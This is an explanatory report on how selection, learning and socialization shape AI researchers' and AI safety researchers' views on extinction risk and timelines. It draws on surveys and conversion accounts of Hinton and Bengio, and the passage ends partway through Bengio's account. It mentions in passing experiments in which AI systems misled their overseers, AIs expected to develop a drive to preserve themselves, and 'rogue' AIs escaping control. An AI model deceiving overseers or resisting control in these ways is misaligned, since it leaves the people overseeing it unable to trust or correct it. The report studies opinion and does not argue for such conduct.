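# Selection, Learning and Socialization in the Views of AI Researchers

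## What has to be separated

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon machines will match people at most kinds of work, and about how likely such machines are to cause a catastrophe. A person's forecast of when machines will reach that level is called a timeline. An extinction-level risk estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In this report, an AI researcher is anyone who publishes or works in machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, and an AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. The two groups' views differ from each other and from those of people outside the field. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI-caused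 extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

When a group holds an unusual belief, its members may have acquired the belief through membership, or they may have joined because they already held it. For example, De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites a survey in which 72% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% of other philosophers, and notes that the correlation does not show the direction of causation. De Cruz then asked 139 philosophers of religion about their histories. About 36% gave their religious identity or experience as a reason for choosing the specialty. About 12% had moved from belief to nonbelief and 9% from nonbelief to belief, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the specialty makes its members religious. However, the answers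 rely on memory and come only from people who stayed in the specialty.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the same reasoning to AI. People who are already optimistic about progress should be more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic should be more likely still to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. In a set of collected predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Selection would produce that pattern, but it would also appear if AGI researchers knew more about the subject, which AI Impacts grants is hard to rule out.

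How much weight a field's agreement deserves depends partly on how its members came to hold their views. If a hundred researchers arrived undecided and became worried after examining the evidence, their agreement reflects a hundred judgments of that evidence, but if they took the job because they were already worried, it mostly reflects who applied. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) describes a similar dispute among philosophers over whether non-experts should defer to the theist majority among specialists. The main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias might explain the majority. In AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Sempere (2023),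 in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suspects that high estimates of risk are partly due to selection in which arguments people discover and pass on. These effects do not make a belief false, since someone may join a field because they saw the answer early. AI Impacts also notes that if the gap between AGI researchers and the rest is not a bias, one group has information that the others lack.

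### Five processes

*Entry selection* is the part of a group's distinctive view that its members held before they joined. A student who expects human-level machines within twenty years is more likely to apply for a doctorate in AI than a classmate who thinks the idea is hopeless. New doctoral students therefore tend to be optimistic about AI before they are taught anything.

*Learning* is a change of view that evidence or arguments cause after someone enters a field, whoever supplies them. One of De Cruz's respondents began university as a theist, read Hume's *Dialogues* in his second year and concluded that Hume had undermined every rational ground he had for believing in God. It would also count as learning if a friend had given him the same argument.

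*Socialization* is a change of view after entering the field that is caused by what colleagues believe, reward or expect, apart from the evidence they offer. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academic AI researchers used to avoid speculating about the future. The "AI winters", periods when the field was known for overpromising, had left researchers cautious and inclined to value rigorous results over predictions. A student who started long after the last winter could pick up this caution by noticing what supervisors praised. Researchers who study doctoral education use the word more broadly. In *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group* (2024), socialization includes coursework and laboratory training as well as the last stage, in which a student internalizes the role of an independent scholar. Much of that would count as learning under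 the narrower definition.

*Exit selection* is the change in a group's average view caused by who leaves it. The same physics paper cites research linking poor socialization to decisions to leave graduate school. If the students who never accepted a department's outlook drop out, those who remain will agree more than the entering class did, even though none of them has changed their mind.

*Period change* is a change of view that happens to everyone over the same years, inside and outside the field. Sarma and colleagues illustrate it with forecasts. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a definition that is easier to meet. A safety researcher who joined the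 field in 2020 and now has much shorter timelines has therefore changed in the same way as many people who never joined.

### The arithmetic

Learning and socialization together make up the *field effect*: how much entrants changed beyond what they would have changed outside the field. With that term in place, the gap that an observer sees today splits into three parts:

*present gap between members and outsiders = gap before entry + (entrants' change − outsiders' change) + (present members − all who ever entered)*

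This example uses invented averages for each group's estimate of extinction-level risk. Among people who never join the field, the average rises from 6% to 10% over some years. People who do join average 18% just before they enter and 27% at the end of the period, counting those who have since left. Those still in the field at the end average 30%. The present gap between them and people who never joined is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points.

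- The gap before entry is 18 − 6 = 12 points, which is entry selection.
- Entrants rose by 9 points and outsiders by 4, so the field effect is 5 points.
- Present members stand 3 points above the average of everyone who ever entered (30 − 27), which is exit selection.

Period change does not contribute to the gap, because the entrants' 9-point rise includes the same 4-point rise seen among outsiders. Exit could account for 3 points even if most entrants stayed, for example if one in five had left and the leavers now averaged 15%.

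The three parts always sum to the present gap because the intermediate averages cancel. The averages themselves are hard to get. A survey of present members gives only the 30%. Getting the 18% requires asking people before they join, and getting the 27% requires finding those who left. A panel survey, which asks the same people again, could provide both if it kept following people after they left the field. Even then, anyone who stopped worrying after leaving the field would lower the 27%, making the field effect look smaller and exit selection look larger than they were when that person left.

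### Outsiders as a yardstick

The 5 points are a "field effect" only if entrants, had they stayed out, would have changed as much as outsiders did. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and the method that relies on it difference-in-differences. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody observes how entrants would have changed outside the field, but one can ask whether it is plausible given people's reasons for joining.

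*Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows which reasons for joining do not bias the comparison. The parallel-trends assumption holds for a whole class of selection processes exactly when the change people would have undergone anyway is unrelated, on average, to whatever drives them to join. Entrants may therefore start from a different level. If people join AI safety because of a lifelong anxious temperament, the comparison is still valid, provided that anxious people outside the field would have moved by the same 4 points as everyone else. But if an analyst can say nothing about why people join, the assumption is safe only if every person's view would have shifted by the same amount without entry, which no one should expect of opinions about AI.

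Temporary states of mind cause a subtler problem. Suppose people tend to apply for safety jobs soon after a book or news story has alarmed them, and some of that alarm would have faded anyway. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) shows that the parallel trends assumption can tolerate some selection like this, as long as the temporary part of people's views would not have changed differently among joiners and non-joiners. If it would have, the error in a simple case given by Ghanem and colleagues is the rate of fading multiplied by the initial difference between the groups. In the example, the initial difference is 12 points. If a tenth of it would have faded anyway, entrants would have lost 1.2 points relative to outsiders without joining, so the true field effect is 6.2 points instead of 5.

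A large gap before entry thus makes the estimate fragile, and a large gap is likely in AI safety. The natural remedy is to compare entrants with outsiders who resembled them before entry. Ghanem and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme, using a randomized experiment as the benchmark. Adjusting for background characteristics narrowed the initial gap and brought the estimate closer to the experimental one.

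The choice of scale matters as well. Percentage points treat a move from 1% to 6% as equal to a move from 50% to 55%, although the former is a sixfold increase and the latter a nudge. The usual alternative is log-odds. The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Redoing the middle step on this scale, and treating each group average as if it were one person's estimate, gives the following:

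- Outsiders' odds go from 6/94 to 10/90, a rise by a factor of 1.74, or 0.55 in log-odds.
- Entrants' odds go from 18/82 to 27/73, a rise by a factor of 1.68, or 0.52 in log-odds.
- The field effect is 0.52 − 0.55, or about −0.03.

Measured this way, the 5-point difference disappears. If entrants' odds had grown by the same factor as outsiders', entrants would have ended at 27.6%, slightly above the 27% they reached. Comparing odds makes sense under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, because a piece of news multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on the news's strength. Two people who read the same news and agree on its strength will move equally in log-odds, but the one who started at 18% will gain more percentage points than the one who started at 6%. The apparent field effect in the example could therefore come entirely from everyone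 reading the same news.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the assumption holds on every scale essentially only if entry is as good as random, if the spread of views in each group would have stayed the same over time, or if the population is a mixture of people who fit one description and people who fit the other. People do not enter AI safety at random, and opinion about AI has changed over time. The same problem affects timelines, since *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, warns that if the assumption holds for a quantity, it will generally fail for the quantity's logarithm. If outsiders' expected wait for human-level AI shrinks from 40 years to 20 and entrants' from 20 to 10, entrants changed half as much in years but the same amount in proportion. An analyst has to choose between these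 comparisons, and justify the choice, before seeing the results.

### Two causes inside one number

Even if the 5 points survive all this, we still can't tell from them whether entrants learned something or adopted their colleagues' views. Entrants may have studied experiments in which AI systems misled their overseers, and found the results alarming. Or they may have noticed that everyone they admired gave estimates near 30%, and that an estimate of 5% puzzled their colleagues. Either process could produce a rise from 18% to 27%.

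De Cruz retells an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen that shows how closely the influence of arguments and the influence of company can be linked. Most Oxford graduate students of Cohen's generation accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen found it troubling that the choice of graduate school should settle a philosophical question. But the Harvard students presumably also heard the case against the distinction more often, and from people who could put it well, so they may have been responding to the arguments available to them there. Separating the two causes takes evidence in which the argument varies while the company stays the same, or the other way round.

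### When does a person enter?

Separating selection from learning and socialization requires a date of entry into the field, and in AI safety the obvious date, the start of the first job, comes late. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* recounts a web designer's change of career. In late 2025 the designer watched a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and was immediately gripped by the existential risks in it. The designer then took an introductory course on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and by the end was sure about wanting to work on AI safety. The volunteering and career advice came after that. A survey on the first day of a job would record this person as worried before entry, even though the worry came from a video and a course that were both part of the route by which people reach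 the field.

The route to a job can be long, which leaves ample room for learning and socialization before any employer is involved. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) recounts the job search of its author, who had last applied for a job in 1994 and first heard of effective altruism from a son in 2022. By the end of 2024 the author had put about 740 hours into courses, conferences, 21 job applications and meetings with some 140 people, and was still looking for a position in March 2025. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen people with an average of fifteen years' professional experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career transition they had made.

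Choosing a different entry date changes the result, even when the underlying opinions are the same. Suppose that in the invented example, the people who later took jobs were at 9% when they started their first book on AI risk, and outsiders were at 5%. If we count starting the book as entry, the gap before entry is only 4 points. The people who later took jobs then rose by 18 points while outsiders rose by 5, so the field effect is 13 points.

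That calculation is flawed because it follows only the readers who went on to a job. Many others read the same book and took no further interest. If reading the book counts as entry, they also entered, and soon left. If all readers together stood at 7% when they opened the book and stand at 13% today, most of the gap now appears as exit selection.

| What counts as entry (invented numbers) | Gap before entry | Field effect | Exit selection | Present gap |
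|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| First book, for readers who later took a job | 4 | 13 | 3 | 20 |
| First book, for every reader | 2 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

All three rows describe the same world. The middle row is the most misleading because it makes the field look persuasive in general, when it persuaded only some people. It is also the closest to what one gets by asking current researchers how they came to their views. A careful study would record several dates for each person, such as first contact with the arguments, first course or reading group, and first paid work, and would try to find the people who stopped at each stage.

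### Selection on persuadability

The contrast between the last two rows comes from a form of selection that a survey of opinions before entry would miss. Suppose two students both put the risk at 10%, then take the same course, after which one says 40% and the other 11%. The first applies for a job in AI safety and the second goes into finance. They started with the same estimate but differed in how far the arguments would move them, so the field ends up with people who find its arguments persuasive.

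The student's change is real, and it is learning if it came from the arguments. But an average rise of 5 points among people who chose to enter is a poor guide to what would happen to a machine learning researcher who has turned down every invitation to a safety workshop.

The comparison with outsiders can also mislead if the people who enter are easier to persuade. Ghanem and colleagues consider people who enter because they expect a large effect on themselves. If people know what they would gain and give up by entering, the comparison is sound only when the change they would have undergone outside is unrelated to both. That seems doubtful here, because someone whom a safety course would change a lot would probably also respond to podcasts and news stories at home. If the entrants in the example would have risen by 7 points without entering, instead of the outsiders' 4, the field effect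 falls from 5 points to 2. This error runs in the opposite direction to the one from fading alarm, and either can be larger.

The same ambiguity affects simpler findings about familiarity with AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, reports that those who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to be sympathetic to the arguments for AI risk. Exposure may have persuaded them, but it is just as possible that people already inclined to accept such arguments keep reading about them, while others stop early and are still unfamiliar and unconcerned when surveyed.

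## What comparing groups shows, and what it cannot show

Comparisons of groups at a single moment are the easiest evidence to collect. They can show how much two groups' views differ, but they are much less useful for explaining how the difference arose.

### The size of the gap

In February 2026, 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related work, answered a survey about the future of AI. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody answered below 5%. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

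Researchers who publish on AI in general give lower estimates of risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent who reached the end received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and everyone received a fourth question about the long-run effects of human-level AI.

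| Group and date | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% |

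The question with the 100-year limit is the closest to the one the safety leaders answered, so the fairest comparison is 25% for the leaders against 5% for the AI authors. The lowest answer from any leader equals the median answer among AI authors.

However, the leaders' mean is only about twice the AI authors' mean, whereas their median is five times as high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the AI authors' mean on the question without a time limit was 16.2%. Between 41% and 51% of AI authors, depending on the question, put the risk at 10% or more, and some put it far higher. The typical members of the two groups disagree sharply, but a large minority of AI authors gave estimates that would be ordinary among the leaders.

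Question wording explains an unknown part of the remaining difference. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the loss-of-control question should get a lower answer than the general one. Yet its median answer was twice as high, from a random subset of the same researchers. Disempowerment also complicates the comparison, because one of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked only about extinction, 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for AI by 2100, as Grace and colleagues note. That is close to the AI authors' figure, although the specialists' work was much more like the leaders'.

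The gap in timelines is even harder to reduce to one number. AI authors' forecast of 2047 was for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when every occupation would be automatable, which is nearly the same event, and their forecast was 2116. Like the 2116 question, the safety leaders' definition of AGI concerns jobs, but it requires only nine in ten. Depending on the question, AI authors' forecast is 14 or 83 years later than the leaders'. The leaders were also surveyed more than two years after the AI authors. The forecast that reached 2047 had moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone, so change over time could explain much of a 14-year gap.

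Results from a more recent survey of AI authors would help. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods listed the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers to measure what AI researchers think.

Other recent surveys asked different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 international AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to bring catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic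 risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can want that because they worry about jobs or misinformation, so the result doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

A group can be very worried without having worked in AI safety. Before an event at Harvard University, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience nearly the same question as the AI Impacts survey. The median answer fell in the 40–60% bracket, well above the safety leaders' 25%. Some of the difference between the audience and AI authors may come from the answer brackets, an extra phrase about AI developing "unimpeded", or the two years between the surveys. The paper also points to the obvious explanation that the audience selected itself. If choosing to attend an event can produce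 a group this worried, choosing a career in AI safety could surely do the same.

### Who answers

These figures come only from people who agreed to take part. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, refused to take part. If researchers who dismiss AI risk are less likely to respond than those who fear it, the median of 5% is too high, and the true gap between AI authors and safety leaders is wider than it looks.

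The survey team tried to prevent this. Their invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate, and sent at least four reminders. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so few unworried people could have quit when extinction came up.

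To learn about the people who never started the survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates of extinction-level risk (a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America), so the lower response rate in Asia would pull the overall figure down.

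Demographic checks of this kind can't detect people who stay away because of their opinions. The most persuasive evidence on that point comes from respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. AI Impacts reports that they also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk. This evidence is less useful for ruling out the possibility that the survey is missing researchers who have thought hard about AI risk and rejected it, because those researchers wouldn't be in this group anyway. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only twelve replied, and two of them cited objections to the consequences they expected from such research.

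In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, say 17.5% against 12.5%, they would make up only about half of the researchers invited, and any stronger bias would push the true median below 5%. Differences in response rate of that size are ordinary, as the figures for industry and for women show, but nobody has shown that one exists for opinions about risk.

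Grace and colleagues also cite a lower estimate from a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which questioned authors from two of the same conferences and had a response rate of about 20%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The AI Impacts team got 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so a trend over time does not obviously explain the difference. A cautious reading is that the typical AI author's estimate lies between 2% and 10%, still far below the safety leaders'.

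The leaders' survey has the opposite problem. Its 59 respondents were attendees who allowed the organizers to publish their answers, and the organizers warned that such people had probably already decided that the risks deserved their attention. Some answered after reading memos circulated for the meeting. The 25% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of opinion among AI safety researchers in general, let alone among everyone who has ever considered the field.

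### Familiarity and concern

In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI's effects were somewhat more worried. The median estimate of extinction-level risk was 9% among those who had given the matter "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% among those who had given it little or very little.

The association is weaker than it first appears, because on the separate question about long-run effects both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. People who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes, 15% against 10%. Perhaps people who think more about advanced AI also tend to expect it to matter a great deal, for better or worse. Grace and colleagues also report, in another table, that 71% of people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought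 little. A group in which 71% answered above 10% can't have a median of 5%, so one of the two tables must contain an error. The medians for extinction-level risk are safer to rely on.

Learning, entry selection and socialization could each explain the difference between 9% and 5%. The arguments may have persuaded people who began near 5% to raise their estimates, the worried group's members may already have been at 9% when they first took an interest, or they may have moved towards the high estimates of the people they met. The survey asked how much thought people had given the subject, but not what they had believed before or whom they talked to. Grace and colleagues also caution that selection may play a part, since people may think a lot about the subject because they are concerned.

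Severin Field measured familiarity more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

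The two clusters don't divide neatly into the worried and the unworried. In the sample as a whole, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. People can agree that researchers should be concerned without being very worried themselves, so the 78% doesn't measure the same kind of worry as the safety leaders' 25%.

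Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew about it, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

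A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and a handful of respondents could be responsible for most of that correlation. AI safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, at most about ten people, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship at which Field carried out the study. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. The published percentages are consistent with a standard deviation of 1.3 in respondents' ratings of their knowledge of instrumental convergence. If the safety researchers rated their knowledge two points above everyone else's, they would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Part of the link between knowing the terms and worrying may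 therefore arise simply because safety researchers know the language of their own field.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. If so, reading some of it should make people less sceptical. The survey included a small test in which respondents read one of four short texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts argued that advanced technology posed serious dangers, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Agreement shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A brief excerpt is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature. The claim that unfamiliarity explains scepticism therefore still rests on a correlation.

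### Who keeps reading

AI safety researchers sometimes answer sceptics by asking whether they have engaged with the arguments. In *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that people who find an argument weak tend to stop reading about it, so those who know it best will mostly be people it persuaded. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the argument is sound. Sempere applies the same reasoning to the case that AI could be catastrophic.

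An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A thousand researchers start a series of five texts on AI risk, each building on the one before. The case is weak, and each text convinces only half of its readers. The rest stop reading. The 31 who remain after the fifth text know the whole case and accept it. A survey of them would find unanimous support, though 97% of those who started had rejected the case at some point.

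Now suppose the case is strong, and each text convinces 90% of its readers. About 590 people finish, and they too are unanimous, so the survey of experts gives the same result for the strong case and the weak one. Telling the two apart would require counting the people who stopped and finding out why, since some stop because they are busy or bored.

This argument has good replies, the most important being that many unworried researchers never started reading about AI risk, so they can't have rejected the arguments for it. Most of Field's respondents had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence." The AI Impacts question about prior thought used "I can't remember thinking about this" to illustrate its lowest answer. Counting these people as unconvinced readers would overstate the case against AI risk, an error as bad as overstating the case for it by counting only enthusiasts.

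Some people keep studying arguments they reject because they want to refute them or because a colleague insists. Among Field's respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% still believed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of everyone else. The 29% is only about seven people, which is enough to show that disagreement doesn't always drive people away, but too few to show how often it does.

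The engagement argument can also be taken too far. It applies to any specialist subject with voluntary readers, including subjects where the specialists are right. It gives a reason to put less weight on the specialists' agreement, but someone who accepts it still has to judge their arguments on the merits. Even if the group is unanimous because everyone else left, the people who stayed may have changed their minds because of good reasoning.

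### Would knowing more machine learning reduce worry?

Unlike safety researchers, many AI researchers suspect that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI authors how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 44% answered "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely".

Some evidence links concern about AI to less familiarity with it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, although the same small group of safety researchers could also explain this. In a 2023 poll of American voters that Grace and colleagues cite, people who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who had not.

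However, AI authors have far more experience with AI than voters do, and Grace and colleagues found them about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. More than half of these authors also gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Ignorance of machine learning can't explain their answers, although it might explain why some people outside the field give much higher probabilities.

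The engagement argument also applies to the claim in reverse. Someone who thinks advanced AI is probably disastrous has a reason not to spend ten years learning to build it, so the people who know the most about machine learning may have been comfortable with advanced AI from the start. Safety researchers and their critics each point to knowledge the other side lacks, and in both cases people chose whether to acquire it.

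Comparing AI researchers by experience at least means comparing people who all chose the same profession. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share was 54% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. The pattern is less clear for citations, with a share of 62% among researchers with at least 100 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000.

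The decline in worry with years in the field could mean that working on AI gradually calms people down, or that researchers who entered twenty years ago, when AI was far less capable, were less worried from the beginning. The measure also sorts people by opinion, because it counts years in a person's *current* field. A researcher who spends fifteen years on computer vision, becomes alarmed and moves to AI safety is counted as a newcomer.

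## Researchers who became worried

Several well-known researchers have described how they became worried about AI after years in the field, a change that a survey taken at one moment cannot explain. Their accounts describe what they believed, when their beliefs changed, and what else happened around that time. The order of these events can rule out some explanations for a particular researcher's change of view, but a few famous cases cannot show how common each explanation is.

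A *conversion* is a researcher's lasting move towards serious concern about AI catastrophe. Five questions help in reading an account of one:

- What did the person believe before, and does a record from the time confirm it? Someone who was already uneasy has changed less than someone who thought the danger absurd.
- Did the change come before or after the person entered the field? Only a change after entry can be part of the field effect.
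- What cause does the person name? A new AI system, an argument and the example of a respected friend point to different processes.
- Who were the person's colleagues, and what did they believe? Socialization is a plausible cause if they already held the new view. If they rejected it, their influence would have pushed the other way.
- What did the change cost or earn the person? People have little to gain from deciding that their life's work may be harmful. They may have a lot to gain from a belief that makes them welcome at a new employer.

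### Memory and respectable reasons

Accounts written after the event are least reliable about earlier beliefs and about causes. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their views on many issues, including busing to integrate schools. Some days later the students discussed busing in small groups, where a student working with the experimenters argued persuasively against the group's position. Many changed their minds. When the experimenters asked them to recall their original answers, the students gave answers close to their new opinions.

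The same error would distort research on AI opinion. Suppose a researcher put extinction-level risk at 5% on entering the field, puts it at 30% now, and remembers having said 20%. A survey that relied on memory would show a rise of 10 percentage points instead of 25, and the other 15 would look like the effect of entry selection. People may also err in the opposite direction. A conversion story is more impressive if it begins with a confident sceptic, so someone who tells theirs often may come to exaggerate how sceptical they were.

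Causes are even harder to remember correctly, because people may never have known them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and when asked whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it.

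Scientists explaining a change of mind also tend to pick reasons that other scientists respect. It is much more comfortable to say "GPT-4 could do things I thought impossible" than "The people I admire had started to worry", even to oneself. Even honest accounts are therefore likely to under-report socialization.

Researchers may misremember how they became worried, and older texts can partly correct for this. An old lecture can show what someone believed at the time. It can't show why they changed their mind, but it can sometimes rule out their explanation, as when a researcher credits a book with a view they had published before reading it.

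### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, for decades before he left Google in May 2023, at the age of 75. According to Fortune (2026), he left so that he could speak freely about risk, and told the *New York Times* that he had previously believed general AI was decades away. He has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. His views seem to have changed quickly. In an interview quoted by the news agency UNB, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

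One reason he gave was the performance of language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Fortune (2023), he told the BBC that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, far exceeded any person in general knowledge and could already do simple reasoning. He expected rapid improvement.

Hinton's other reason was that he came to think digital hardware had advantages no brain could match. For years he had believed that neural networks were inferior to brains, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. MIT Sloan quotes him explaining that a digital intelligence survives the loss of its hardware, because another machine can run the same instructions. In a talk at Cambridge that May, he added that computers calculate exactly and can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Human speech carries about 39 bits per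 second. By this reasoning, a machine that used only the principles behind human intelligence would end up more capable than a human.

Anyone could have pointed out in 1990 that programs can be copied and brains cannot. By 2023 there was also evidence that neural networks might be good enough for this difference to matter. The language models therefore more likely set off Hinton's change of view, and the argument about digital minds may explain why he drew such a dramatic conclusion from them.

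Hinton became worried after a whole career in AI research, so selection into the field cannot explain his worry. The influence of colleagues is harder to rule out. In 2012 Hinton won an image-recognition contest with two graduate students, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had become chief scientist at OpenAI by the time TIME profiled Hinton. Conversations with former students could have given Hinton evidence, or he could have become worried because they were worried, or both. The published interviews don't establish which happened.

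The change caused Hinton some distress, and he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months. Less can be inferred from his leaving Google, however, because a 75-year-old gives up less by resigning than a researcher with thirty working years ahead.

Hinton's earlier view also needs better evidence than his own later statements. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reports that he was still worried in April 2025, when he told CBS News that he hadn't expected AI to get this far in only 40 years. That agrees with what he said in 2023, but he made both statements from memory, after his view had changed. Lectures and interviews from the 2010s would be a much stronger check.

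### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has described his change of mind in more detail. In 2023 he published several essays on AI risk, including one on how "rogue" AIs might arise, meaning systems that escape human control and cause catastrophic harm. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) asks why he took so long to worry and why many of his colleagues were still not worried.

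Bengio began research in 1986 and for most of his career thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. In the book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines whose behaviour does not match their intentions. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course.

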